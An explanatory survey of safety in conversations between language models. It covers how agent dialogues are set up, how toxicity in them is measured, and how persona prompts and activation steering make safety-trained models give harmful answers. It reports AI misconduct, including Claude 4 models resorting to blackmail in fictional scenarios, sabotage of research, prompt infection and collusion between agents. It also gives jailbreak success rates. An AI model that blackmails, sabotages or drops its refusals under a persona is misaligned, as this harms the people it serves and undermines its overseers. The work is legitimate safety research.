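# Safety behaviour of language models in conversation with each other

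## What changes when a language model talks to another model instead of a person?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train these programs further to turn them into useful and safe chat assistants. A safe assistant declines to help with dangerous projects and stays civil even when the user is rude. For most of their history, chat assistants have talked with people, but developers now also connect models to each other. One model negotiates a purchase with another, a group of models writes software, and on some platforms only models post. Researchers call a model an agent when it acts over several turns in a given role, under its own instructions and sometimes with memory or tools. Whether safe behaviour carries over to a conversation among agents depends in part on how such a conversation works.

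### How two models hold a conversation

A chat model receives a conversation as one long text in which every message has a label. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the training method of that name, describes the three traditional labels. The system message contains standing instructions, the user messages contain what the person wrote, and the assistant messages contain the model's own replies. Software called the chat template puts the messages in order, inserts markers between them, checks that user and assistant messages alternate, and ends the text with a cue for the next assistant message, which the model then writes. The text available to the model at that point is its context window, or context.

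The "user" in a conversation with a language model need not be a person. OpenAI (2024) noted in the first version of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, that the application sets the label on each message. It described "user" as covering input from end users or serving as a catch-all for data that someone wants to give the model. To make two models talk, an experimenter keeps a separate context for each and copies each new message from one into the other. According to *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), a benchmark of cooperation between agents, the most straightforward method is to deliver the partner's messages under the user label, as if a person had typed them.

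Suppose that one agent wants to book a hotel room for a client and another represents the hotel. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025), in *Echoing*, ran many dialogues of this kind at Salesforce. Each agent has a system prompt with its role, its goals and a private measure of success, and neither agent has access to the other's. The customer's agent opens the dialogue, which makes it the initiator, and the hotel's agent is the responder. Some providers do not accept a history that begins with an assistant message, so the software first gives the initiator a filler line under the user label. After three messages the two contexts look like this:

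| Text | Label in the customer agent's context | Label in the hotel agent's context |
|---|---|---|
| Customer agent's instructions | system | absent |
| Hotel agent's instructions | absent | system |
| Filler line | user | absent |
| Message 1: request for a room | assistant | user |
| Message 2: offer with a price | user | assistant |
| Message 3: lower counter-offer | assistant | user |

Messages 1 and 2 make up one round. Each message has the label "assistant" in the context of the model that wrote it and "user" in the other model's context, even when the model that wrote it is playing a customer.

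Experimenters set up these conversations in different ways. They can add a prefix that marks a message as coming from another agent. In *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), two models planned a research study together, each under a persona prompt (an instruction that tells a model which character to play). A neutral opening line replaced the missing first message, and later turns began with a short reminder to stay in character. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (Maiti et al., 2025) used a nearly minimal set-up. A Mistral model and a Llama model ran as separate processes with no shared memory and exchanged plain text files. Each conversation began with a seed sentence and ran for 25 rounds without further human input, with at most 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) per message. Dialogue between two different models, as in this experiment, is called mixed-play,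 and dialogue between two copies of one model is called self-play.

### What safety training covers

Developers teach safe behaviour largely through example chats in which a person asks and the assistant answers. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that nearly all the harmlessness training environments for Anthropic's Claude 4 models were chats with a user, without tools. This had been enough for models that people mostly chatted with, but when the models acted on their own in fictional office scenarios, some resorted to blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that when safety training covers a situation too little, a model falls back on what it learned from its original training text, including science fiction about AI. They also observed that in a test about the sabotage of cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when it played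 an AI with a name other than Claude.

Training on chats can also improve a model's behaviour outside chats. The same researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on a small set of conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma. Its misconduct in the autonomous scenarios, averaged across three tests, fell from 22% to almost zero. Since Claude 4, Anthropic has also added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to its training. But the three tests gave the model tools and a dilemma, so they don't show how it would behave in a fifty-message conversation with another model.

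According to *Alignment Backfire* (2026), a study of groups of agents in 16 languages, safety tests usually assess one response to one isolated prompt, and even benchmarks built for multi-agent settings score the agents one by one.

Written guidance has started to address conversations between models. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the behaviour the company wants from its models and is used in their training, defines users by their role in the conversation, whether they are people or models. A copy of Claude that assigns work to other copies is therefore their operator or user, and it should treat the results they return as information rather than commands. Claude does not have to follow instructions from an agent negotiating on someone else's behalf. This last distinction is hard to apply in the way experimenters connect models, because a rival negotiator's message arrives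 under the user label, which normally marks the person the assistant serves. Unless a prefix or the system prompt identifies the sender, the model has to infer who it is from the content.

### Where the differences could matter

The most obvious difference is that no person is there to object when the conversation goes wrong. Someone booking a room will usually object if the assistant talks nonsense. In one dialogue that Shekkizhar and colleagues print, the customer's agent starts talking like hotel staff and proposes a package, and the hotel's agent eventually accepts it without remarking on the switch. They call this failure echoing, though role mirroring is a plainer name, since the agent drops its own role and takes on its partner's. It occurred in 5% to 70% of dialogues, depending on the model and the setting. A person would plausibly have stepped in, but the study didn't test this,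 because all of its more than 2,500 conversations were between agents.

Each model's output also becomes the other's next input. Shekkizhar and colleagues write the message at turn t as mₜ = πᵢ(sₜ, mₜ₋₁), where πᵢ is the model producing the message, sₜ is its private state, including its history and instructions, and mₜ₋₁ is its partner's last message. In a chat with a person, about half of the messages come from the person, but here the models write every message after the opening.

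Errors can accumulate in two senses when language models talk to each other. In the looser sense, a longer conversation gives more chances for an error. If each message had an independent 1% chance of being abusive, a 50-message dialogue would have about a 40% chance of containing at least one abusive message (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.395), even though neither model's behaviour had worsened. In the stricter sense, the first abusive message makes another more likely, because it stays in both models' contexts and both continue from it. Whether this happens has to be tested, since a refusal also stays in both contexts and could help preserve good behaviour.

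Experimenters also usually give at least one of the models a role other than assistant, because two assistants have little to talk about. Models are not very good at playing these roles. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, found that models trained as assistants imitate human users poorly, and that better assistants were worse at it. In *CAMEL* (2023), an early system in which an "AI user" gave instructions to an "AI assistant", the assistant sometimes began to instruct the user, who obeyed. Without a special signal for the end of a task, the pair could go on thanking each other and saying goodbye indefinitely. In the Salesforce dialogues, too, the customer agents lost their role more often than the sellers, and Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that training data may favour the company's side. None of this is dangerous by itself, but it means that one of the two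 models often plays a character somewhat different from the assistant that its developer trained to be safe, and a persona prompt that asks for a hostile character increases the difference.

### Toxic language and harmful compliance

Safety can fail in at least two ways when models talk to each other, and the two are easily confused. One is toxic language, such as insults, threats and hateful remarks. Researchers usually measure it with a classifier, a program that gives each message a score between 0 and 1. The other is harmful compliance, in which an agent carries out an unsafe request that it should refuse.

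Toxic language and compliance with a harmful request can each occur without the other. If one agent asks another for working malware and gets only insults, the reply is toxic but the request has failed. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which simulates consulting firms, illustrates the reverse case. In one scenario, about manipulating election sentiment, the finished product is a business proposal with an executive summary, deployment steps and success metrics. Such a document can lay out a harmful plan in professional language that a toxicity classifier would not flag. A low toxicity score is therefore weak evidence that a dialogue was safe.

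A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what its safety training should prevent. It may result in toxicity or harmful compliance. Most jailbreaks studied so far came from people. When two models talk, the jailbreak may come from the other model, so a jailbroken model could jailbreak its partner.

### Pairs, teams and populations

The hotel dialogue involves a pair of agents, which is the simplest setting and the easiest to control. The two agents may have different goals. In a team, several agents share a task and usually a goal, and they need not take turns strictly. Shen and colleagues let their consultants send emails, while their programmers worked through tickets and a shared codebase, so one agent's output could reach another as a file without ever appearing as a chat message. Populations are larger and less organised. On a platform where models post and reply, there may be no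 common task, and a post enters the context of every agent that retrieves it.

In *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (December 2025), Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues proposed a taxonomy of risks arranged by scale. The micro level covers direct exchanges between two to five agents. Its risks include semantic drift, in which agents gradually come to understand key terms differently, and prompt infection, in which one model accepts an instruction buried in another's output. At the meso level, with dozens to hundreds of agents, similar models may settle too early on the same wrong answer, or reuse each other's errors until these spread through the group. The macro level covers whole systems, and its risks include collusion, polarisation and escalating conflict, which repairs to individual agents can no longer fix.

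Bisconti and colleagues use the term Emergent Systemic Risk Horizon for the boundary beyond which a group of models becomes unstable even though each model remains aligned (that is, behaves as its developer intended). They propose that three properties determine how close a system is to this boundary: which agents communicate with each other, how much of their reasoning is hidden, and how far their goals diverge. They suggest measures for each, such as the time an error takes to reach half the agents.

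Bisconti and colleagues base their taxonomy on the claim that a system made of safe components can still be unsafe. Prompts, fine-tuning and output filters govern how one model responds to one input, but not what happens when that response becomes another model's input. Each step can therefore pass inspection while the sequence as a whole goes wrong. As evidence, they cite market simulations in which separately aligned agents arrived at prices above the competitive level.

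Bisconti and colleagues present an argument, not an experiment. They call their taxonomy "conceptual and preliminary" and leave its validation to later work. Their claim that individually safe models can form an unsafe system is hard to dispute, since a single example would establish it. Some of their stronger claims, such as that risk events multiply faster than agents or messages, need data that the paper does not supply. They also apply their definition of emergent risk loosely. They say such a risk cannot show up in tests of a single model, but their micro level includes sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), which researchers have long observed in ordinary chats with one assistant.

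Experiments on teams have since produced counterexamples. Shen and colleagues gave 12 tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethics to single agents and to teams built from the same model. With Claude Opus 4.1, the single agents scored 2.92 points higher than the teams on a seven-point ethics scale, and still 2.27 points higher after the researchers removed every outright refusal. A judge model assigned these scores, which correlated only moderately (0.57) with human ratings of 74 proposals, but the human ratings showed the same gap. In the transcripts, when an agent refused to take part, its colleagues stopped emailing it and continued without it, which may explain part of the gap.

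How far a team of agents falls short of a single agent seems hard to predict from the model they run on. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model, to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of true sepsis cases that the team's program caught was about 1 percentage point lower than the share caught by a single agent's program. With the more capable Mythos Preview, it was about 59 points lower, although on another task Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models tested.

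## How is toxicity measured in a dialogue between models, and how far can the scores be trusted?

Toxicity classifiers score pieces of text, but researchers studying conversations between models want to measure the toxicity of speakers and whole dialogues. They therefore choose a unit, such as a message, and score each one. They then use a threshold to label each unit as toxic or not, combine the labels into a rate, and check the labels against people's judgements. Two studies of the same dialogues can report very different figures even if they differ in only one of these steps.

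### From a score to a rate

It is usually most useful to score each message separately and keep the two speakers' scores apart. If an experimenter tells the initiator to insult the responder, every dialogue contains abuse, so the useful measure is how often the responder becomes abusive too. Pooling the two speakers or scoring the whole dialogue as one text hides this, and a whole dialogue may also be too long for the tool. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective API, a free scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. They report that the service scored only the first 501 characters of each input, a limit missing from its documentation. A single message from a model is often longer than that, so an insult at the end of a long, polite reply would not affect the score.

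Studies use different score thresholds to class text as toxic. Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, classed a reply as toxic if Perspective API scored it above 0.6. Hartmann and colleagues give 0.7 as an example of the thresholds in use and note that papers often don't report theirs. A reply that scores 0.65 would count as toxic only under the lower threshold. A threshold that works for one kind of text may fail on another, so it is best to choose it using a separate set of human-labelled dialogues.

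Researchers then use the labels to calculate one of two rates. The message rate is the share of messages labelled toxic, and the dialogue rate is the share of dialogues with at least one such message. Suppose a researcher runs two experiments, each with ten dialogues of twelve rounds, and scores the responder's 120 replies in each experiment. In the first, all seven toxic replies occur in the same dialogue, and in the second, seven dialogues contain one each. The message rate is 7/120, or 5.8%, in both, but the dialogue rate is 10% in the first and 70% in the second.

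Now suppose that in each experiment four of the seven replies score as toxic only because the responder quotes its partner, as in "Please don't call me an idiot." Such a reply is a toxicity echo. When the researcher replaces the quoted insult with a neutral placeholder and rescores the replies, all four fall below the threshold.

| Where the seven toxic replies occur | Message rate | Dialogue rate | Message rate after masking | Dialogue rate after masking |
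|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in one dialogue | 5.8% | 10% | 2.5% | 10% |
| One in each of seven dialogues | 5.8% | 70% | 2.5% | 30% |

Masking lowers the message rate equally in both experiments. It lowers the dialogue rate only in the second, because the one bad dialogue in the first still contains three abusive replies.

Dialogue rates are also very sensitive to false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flags 5% of civil replies adds at most 5 points to the message rate. But if its errors are independent, it will flag at least one reply in about 46% of civil twelve-reply dialogues (1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46). This share grows with the number of replies, so dialogue rates are comparable only between dialogues of the same length.

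Researchers were measuring the share of dialogues with a toxic response before today's chat assistants existed. In *Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers*, Mehrabi, Beirami and colleagues (2022) generated 100 ten-turn conversations with DialoGPT, an early dialogue model. One speaker sent a provocative message on the third turn, and the researchers counted the conversations in which the other gave a toxic response. They scored these responses with three classifiers: Perspective API, a model from the open-source library Detoxify, and a third, more sensitive classifier. The choice of classifier changed which attack looked most dangerous. Provocations in fairly fluent language worked best by the first two classifiers' scores, but an older method that produces meaningless strings of words worked best by the third's.

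Mehrabi and colleagues also asked three crowd workers to read each conversation. The workers found toxic responses at a rate of around 20%, close to Perspective API's figure. They agreed only moderately with each other on toxicity, with a Fleiss kappa between 0.53 and 0.58 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). A classifier cannot agree closely with people who disagree among themselves, so a study should report how well the human raters agree with each other alongside how well the classifier agrees with them.

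Checking toxicity scores against raters' judgements works better if the raters don't know which system wrote the text. The rating instructions in *CausalDetox* (2026), a study of methods for making models less toxic, withhold the model's name and present the outputs in random order. For dialogues, raters also need to see the preceding messages. The sample has to include messages that scored below the threshold, because flagged messages alone can reveal false alarms but not missed abuse.

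### What the tools measure

Perspective API has been the standard tool for toxicity research, but it will run only until 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. The announcement also set February as the last month for usage requests, so as of October 2026 existing users can still score their dialogues, but new users can't apply for access. From next year, nobody will be able to repeat a measurement made with it. Hartmann and colleagues have released its scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets, so researchers can at least compare other tools with it.

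| Tool | Training data | What the output means | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | Moderation verdicts from Wikipedia and comments from other online communities | Likelihood that a reader would find the text toxic | None |
| Detoxify | Comments from three public competitions run by Jigsaw | Likelihood of toxicity, based on Jigsaw's labels | None |
| ToxiGen-RoBERTa | Statements about minority groups written by GPT-3 | Likelihood that a statement is toxic towards a group | None |
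| OpenAI's moderation tool | Not fully public | Flags for 13 policy categories, such as hate and harassment | Only what the submitted text contains |
| Judge model | General text and chat training | Whatever label or rating its instructions request | Whatever the experimenter supplies |

*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, a study of how people differ over what is toxic, describes Perspective API's training data. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxic comments as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments that are "likely to make someone leave a discussion". This definition fits conversations between models poorly, because in most experiments neither model can leave. Hartmann and colleagues also found that Jigsaw's instructions to raters differed from the public definition by allowing them to label a comment toxic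 for rudeness alone, even if it was unlikely to drive anyone away.

Jigsaw's own account of the score is simple. A question about Detoxify on GitHub quotes Perspective API's documentation, according to which a score of 0.8 means that 8 out of 10 people would perceive the comment as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues dispute this. Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset in which half of the comments were toxic, and few real conversations look like that. Suppose that a score of 0.8 correctly meant an 80% chance of toxicity in such a dataset. If only 5% of the messages in a dialogue experiment are toxic, and toxic and civil messages otherwise score as before, a message with the same score has only about a 17% chance of being toxic. (The score multiplies the odds by four, from 1:19 to 4:19.)

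The score also doesn't measure severity. A death threat and a mild insult can both score 0.95 if readers would agree that each is toxic. A rise in the average score over a dialogue may therefore mean that the abuse has become more obvious, more frequent or worse. Because of this limitation, *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025), a study of posts about US immigration, used language models as judges instead of Perspective API or Detoxify.

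Detoxify's advantage is that anyone can keep a copy and run it again later. Its first version was trained on Wikipedia comments, and a version called "Unbiased" was also trained on comments from news sites. The labels come from Jigsaw, which also makes Perspective API, so agreement between the two tools is weak evidence that either is right. Detoxify's developers warn that it scores swearing as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". Unlike most of these tools, ToxiGen-RoBERTa was trained on machine-written text. Hartvigsen and colleagues built its dataset in 2022 from about 274,000 toxic and harmless statements about 13 minority groups, mostly without slurs or swearing. ToxiGen-RoBERTa is better suited to detecting prejudice against a group than to detecting one agent calling another stupid.

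OpenAI's moderation tool returns an overall flag and a result for each category. A study that uses the overall flag counts messages about self-harm together with insults, so the harassment and hate categories are more informative for measuring abuse. Hartmann and colleagues object that researchers access the current model under the name "omni-moderation-latest", and OpenAI can replace the model without changing that name.

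Such changes can be large. Pozzobon and colleagues (2023), in an audit cited by Hartmann and colleagues, rescored a well-known set of toxicity test prompts with a later version of Perspective API. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, which reduced the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 models in a public benchmark. If someone scored a model's dialogues in 2022 and its successor's in 2024, an apparent improvement could have come entirely from changes in the classifier.

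Toxicity scores can also be circular. Google and DeepMind have used Perspective API to remove toxic text from training data, and researchers have then used it to grade the resulting models. If Perspective API missed some kind of abuse during filtering, the model could learn it, and the tool would miss it again in the model's output. A similar problem could arise when a judge model comes from the same family as the agents, since both may fail to recognise the same kinds of abuse.

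A judge model's input can include the conversation before the message it labels, along with written instructions. Guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, which developers train specifically for moderation, similarly take a written policy as part of their input. Whoever writes the instructions or policy decides what counts as abuse. A judge model's results are therefore hard to interpret without its exact prompt, and a small change of wording may matter as much as a new version of the model.

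### How well they work on text written by models

Most of these classifiers were trained on people's comments, so their accuracy may not carry over to text written by models. *HATEBENCH* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight hate speech detectors on 7,838 texts that six models wrote about 34 identity groups, with and without jailbreak prompts. Three researchers labelled the texts by hand. This is the most direct evidence on the question, although hate speech, which attacks people for belonging to a group, is narrower than toxicity.

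Overall, the detectors did fairly well, with F1 scores of 0.82 for Perspective API and 0.85 for OpenAI's moderation tool. (F1 combines precision, the share of flagged texts that are really hateful, with recall, the share of hateful texts that the tool flags.) But the scores depended heavily on which model wrote the text. Perspective API scored 0.88 on texts from GPT-3.5 but only 0.62 on texts from GPT-4, and OpenAI's tool scored only 0.66 on texts from GPT-4.

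Perspective API correctly classified 82% of GPT-3.5's non-hateful texts but only 46% of GPT-4's. Shen, Wu and colleagues attribute much of the drop to swearing. GPT-4 swore in 53% of its non-hateful texts, sometimes as praise, and GPT-3.5 in 17%. Classifiers probably make the same mistake with persona prompts, since a character may swear constantly without attacking its partner. A classifier could then label a dialogue abusive that a reader would find merely coarse.

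*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with current versions and three newer models. GPT-4, GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS-20B produced no hateful texts, even with the two old jailbreak prompts, while Mistral-7B-Instruct produced 1,253 in 1,836 attempts. As models become safer, researchers have fewer toxic texts on which to test the classifiers. Most evidence about the classifiers' recall on model-written abuse therefore comes from old or small models, and recall may differ for a newer model that does become abusive.

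Becker and colleagues replaced most of the human labelling with a judge model, GPT-5-mini. Its labels matched the original human labels on 86% of the HateBench texts and new human labels on 88% of 900 recent texts. It labelled harmless texts hateful (748 of the HateBench texts) more often than it labelled hateful texts harmless (270). Its F1 score was 0.96 for texts about Christians but 0.75 for texts about Asian people, so an average can hide large differences between groups.

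The judge made no errors on the 100 sampled texts from GPT-5-nano or the 100 from GPT-OSS-20B, but about 83% of these two models' responses were refusals, which are easy to recognise. The judge's labels differed from people's on 36% of the texts from OPT, a much weaker model from 2022, mainly because it flagged hate in texts that people considered harmless. A judge's accuracy on well-written refusals is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on a rambling argument between two small models.

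Judge models have often detected toxicity in people's writing better than older tools. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026) examined toxicity among players of otome games, romance games aimed mainly at women. In one comparison, OpenAI's moderation tool classified 89% of posts correctly but found only 12% of the toxic ones. Its accuracy was still high because toxic posts were rare, so missing most of them added few errors. Perspective API found 58% of the toxic posts, while DeepSeek-V3, acting as a judge, found 80% with far fewer false alarms. In *How Growing Toxicity Manifests*, an OpenAI model's ratings correlated at 0.77 with people's ratings on a standard English test set, and a small Gemma model's at 0.72. None of these tests used dialogues between agents, so they support judge models as a reasonable first choice but not as a substitute for human labels.

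### Quoted insults and polite harm

The difference between using an insult and quoting it matters more in a dialogue than in an isolated post. If one agent writes "You are worthless" and the other answers "I don't accept being called worthless", both messages contain the word "worthless". Hartmann and colleagues report that classifiers without context label counterspeech (replies that object to hate) as hateful. In an experiment where one agent starts the abuse, this error would make the other look abusive for defending itself, and it would happen more often the more closely the replies addressed the abusive messages.

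Masking is a partial remedy. The researcher replaces any abusive words in a reply that also occur in the partner's earlier messages with a placeholder, then scores the reply again. But a responder that answers "No, you are the worthless one" is also repeating its partner's word, and masking that word would remove real abuse. A person, or a judge model with access to the dialogue, therefore needs to read the replies whose labels change. The invented example has only four such replies in each experiment, which would take a few minutes to read, and the dialogue rate in the second experiment depends on how they are judged.

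The opposite error is to miss harm that is politely expressed. If a colleague writes that a candidate from a certain group "may struggle with our standards", no word in the sentence would trigger a toxicity classifier. Dammu and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in hiring conversations written by eight language models. They proposed seven measures of what they called covert harms and social threats, including casting doubt on a group's competence or morality, disparaging it, and denying its members opportunities. A judge can apply these measures to a conversation even when no single sentence is rude. Seven of the eight models produced conversations with such harms, which expressed more extreme views about caste than about race.

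More recent work has widened the test from recruitment to public argument. Becker and colleagues describe SoftHateBench, a benchmark of hostile texts written to comply with a platform's rules. Many systems that detect open hate fail on these subtler versions, in which the hostility lies in the argument. Hartmann and colleagues likewise report that Perspective API systematically missed implicit hate that depends on background knowledge. A low toxicity rate in a dialogue between models may therefore reflect polite wording, as it would with the consulting proposals described earlier. A judge needs separate instructions for covert harm and harmful compliance, and people need to check its results for each.

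### Percentile thresholds and dependent messages

Some errors arise after the scoring. If a researcher labels the highest-scoring 10% of messages in an experiment as toxic, then 12 of 120 messages will be labelled toxic, whatever their content. A safety measure that removed all abuse would leave the figure at 10%. Researchers can use such a threshold to find where in a dialogue the highest scores occur, but not to measure how toxic the dialogues are or to compare toxicity between experiments that have their own cut-offs.

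Percentiles are more useful when the comparison set comes from outside the texts being scored. Nudo and colleagues gave models 30 real tweets by a person and asked them to reply to other tweets as that person would. They ranked each generated tweet by the share of the 30 real tweets whose toxicity scores were no higher than its own. In most cases the generated tweets ranked above the middle, which indicates that the models exaggerated the toxicity of the people they imitated. The method did not guarantee this result. However, a reply that outranks 30 friendly tweets may still be fairly friendly. Nudo and colleagues also reported the share of tweets scoring above a fixed threshold of 0.6, which was about 5% for the real users.

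Messages from the same dialogue are also not independent. They share an opening, two personas and all the preceding text, and one insult may lead to the next. Treating the 120 replies in the invented example as independent gives a standard error of 2.1 percentage points for the message rate of 5.8% in both experiments. The standard error should instead be the standard deviation of the ten dialogues' individual message rates, divided by √10.

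This gives 5.8 points when all the toxic replies are in one dialogue and 1.3 points when they are spread over seven. In the first case, the 120 replies contain about as much information as 16 independent ones. Running more dialogues would help more than running the same ten for twice as many rounds, which would make little difference. With so few dialogues, even the corrected standard error is rough. If several dialogues start from the same scenario or persona, grouping the replies by scenario or persona is more appropriate than grouping them by dialogue.

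### How a harassment benchmark labels abuse over several turns

*Echoes of Human Malice in Agents* (Padhi, Lu and colleagues, 2026, first published in October 2025) applies several of these ideas to arguments between a harasser agent and a victim agent. The agents run on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or Gemini 2.0 Flash and exchange up to ten turns. A judge model then receives one turn at a time and answers "true" or "false" for each of eight categories.

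Four of the categories cover short confrontations: flaming (heated, vulgar argument), insults, threats or blackmail, and curses or exclusion. The other four cover persistent harassment: sexual harassment, attacks on race, culture or sexuality, attacks on intelligence, and flooding (repeating a message to drown out the victim). Refusal is a separate label. According to the paper, the judge chooses one category per turn, but the required output format allows it to mark several as true, so the category rates can add up to more than 100%.

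Padhi and colleagues compute four measures from the labels. Their attack success rate is the share of conversations with any of the eight categories in the first five turns. Their refusal rate is the share of all turns in which the judge found a refusal. The two don't have to add up to 100%, because an agent can refuse on one turn and insult its partner on another. They also report the average number of turns before the first abusive one. This average covers only conversations that contain abuse, so a set-up in which abuse is rare but immediate would have a low average. The fourth measure is the rate of each category at each turn, which shows whether the abuse grows.

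The categories are more informative than a single toxicity score, but some don't suit a judge that receives one turn without context. Flooding and persistent harassment both consist of repeated messages, and a single message can't show repetition. The judge found very little flooding in nearly every condition, which may mean that the agents rarely did it or that the judge couldn't detect it.

The agents may also not have produced all of the measured attack success. The first user turn in each conversation comes from a collection of ready-made harassment dialogues, and the formula for attack success doesn't exclude it. For Llama without extra training, the judge found insults in 40.9% to 41.2% of first turns in all four conditions, although the agents' instructions and memories differed widely between conditions. Such similar rates would be expected if the first scored turn was often the ready-made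 one. In that case, some of the recorded successes were present before either agent had written anything. Leaving out the opening turn and scoring the two agents separately would show how much of the success came from each agent.

Three people rated the quality of the ready-made conversations, such as how realistic and severe they were, and their ratings matched a judge's in 69% to 80% of cases. This agreement doesn't establish how accurately the judge recognises an insult or a refusal in the simulations. Two trained annotators labelled individual turns in a sample of the simulations, and their labels could provide the missing comparison with the judge's.

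### What a study should report

Hartmann and colleagues ask the makers of any new toxicity tool to record its version, state what it measures, accept context as input and express how far people disagree. Together with the errors above, these demands suggest a minimum report for studies of dialogues between models:

- the version of each agent's model, its instructions, and the number and length of the dialogues;
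- the speaker whose messages count, and whether ready-made openings count too;
- the classifier's version, its limit on input length and the date of scoring, or a judge model's full prompt, its settings and the context it received;
- a fixed threshold, with the reason for choosing it and the results at a somewhat lower and a somewhat higher one;
- both the message rate and the dialogue rate for each speaker over the same number of rounds, before and after masking quotations;
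- margins of error that treat whole dialogues, or the scenarios behind them, as the units;
- human labels for a random sample that includes low-scoring messages, with the raters' agreement among themselves and with the classifier;
- separate results for refusals, harmful compliance and covert harm;
- the dialogues and their raw scores, where it is safe to release them, so that others can score them again when a classifier changes or closes.

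## How does role-play get a safety-trained model to produce abuse?

A persona prompt can make a polite chat model act like a bully without changing anything the model learned in training. The prompt changes only the text that the model continues, and an insult is a fitting next line in a text about a bully.

### A character in a text

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) explains the behaviour of dialogue agents in terms of next-token prediction. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, based on all the tokens so far. To turn it into a dialogue agent, a developer puts a description of a speaker at the start of the text and lets the model write that speaker's lines. The most likely lines are those that such a speaker would have in the model's training texts. The model therefore writes helpful answers if the description is of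 a helpful assistant, but threats become more likely if it is of a thug, because novels, screenplays and news stories contain many thugs.

Unlike an actor, who studies one part in advance, a model doesn't commit to a single character at the start of a conversation. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A model that agrees to think of an object doesn't actually choose one. If the player asks it to generate its final answer again, it may name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies. Similarly, many characters fit the opening of a conversation, and each new message rules some out. A conversation can therefore lead a model into a part that nobody wrote into its instructions. When two models talk, each one's messages help to define the other's character.

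On this view, a jailbroken model that threatens someone is playing an abusive character, which it can do because its training text is full of such characters. There is no real self behind them, and Shanahan and colleagues call this "role-play all the way down". However, their paper is mainly about models before any safety training. Safety training makes one character, an assistant that refuses certain requests, much more likely than the others. More recent work has looked inside models to find out what happens to the assistant when a persona prompt asks for a different character.

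### The assistant inside the model

As a model processes text, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, and averaged each model's activations for each role. They then subtracted the average over all roles from the average for the model's ordinary assistant behaviour. They call the resulting direction in activation space the Assistant Axis. Roles such as consultant and reviewer lie near the assistant end, and roles such as ghost and bard lie near the other.

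They next tested whether this direction affects safety. Each of their 1,100 test cases paired a harmful question with a persona likely to answer it, such as an extremist. With the persona, the models gave harmful answers in 65.3% to 88.5% of cases, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the question alone. The researchers then steered the models by adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the models wrote. Steering towards the assistant made harmful answers much rarer, mostly because the models gave harmless answers instead, and only slightly because they refused more often. Steering away from the assistant increased harmful answers only a little, but the personas had already made them common, so there was limited room for an increase.

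A second experiment distinguished between the effects of a role's distance from the assistant persona and the role's own traits. A model played one of the 275 roles and answered an innocent question, then received a harmful one in the next turn. The further the first answer was from the assistant, the more often the second was harmful, but the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Moving away from the assistant therefore makes harmful answers possible, but whether they occur depends in large part on the new role's traits.

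Lu and colleagues also tried a fix called activation capping. Whenever the activations' component along the axis falls below a set minimum, the software raises it to that minimum. In Qwen and Llama, this cut harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on ability tests. Given the starting rates, roughly a quarter to a third of the answers would still have been harmful.

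Steering towards a compliant character reduces refusals much more than steering away from the assistant. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, extracted a "compliant persona" direction from two small models. Adding it to Llama 3.1 8B reduced refusals of forbidden requests from 97.4% to 1.6%, but 56.2% of the responses were degenerate and 42.2% counted as real bypasses. In Qwen2.5-7B, refusals fell from 69.0% to 31.9%. The compliant direction was nearly at right angles to the Assistant Axis (a cosine of about 0.1, where 0 is a right angle and 1 is the same direction). Becoming compliant and ceasing to be the assistant are thus largely separate changes, at least in these two models.

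Zhong and Li conclude that the models still compute a refusal but that the persona stops them from expressing it. Their most striking evidence is that removing the compliant direction at layer 20 of Llama brought refusals back to 96.8%. But they had also added the direction at layer 20, so removing it there mostly undoes the intervention before it can have any effect. Removing it at layer 22, after the model had worked with it for two layers, restored refusals to 85.9%, which better supports their claim.

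A persona can also lead a model back to a harmful answer after it has started to refuse. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), researchers strengthened the refusal signal in Falcon-Mamba as it read a role-play jailbreak. The model began to refuse, but the persona was still in its context and drew the reply back towards the harmful answer. Also suppressing the persona reduced the attack's success rate to 17.5%, while suppressing the persona alone left it at 79.5%. On Mistral-7B, the combined method only lowered the rate from 86.0% to 51.0%.

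### Personas in ChatGPT in 2023

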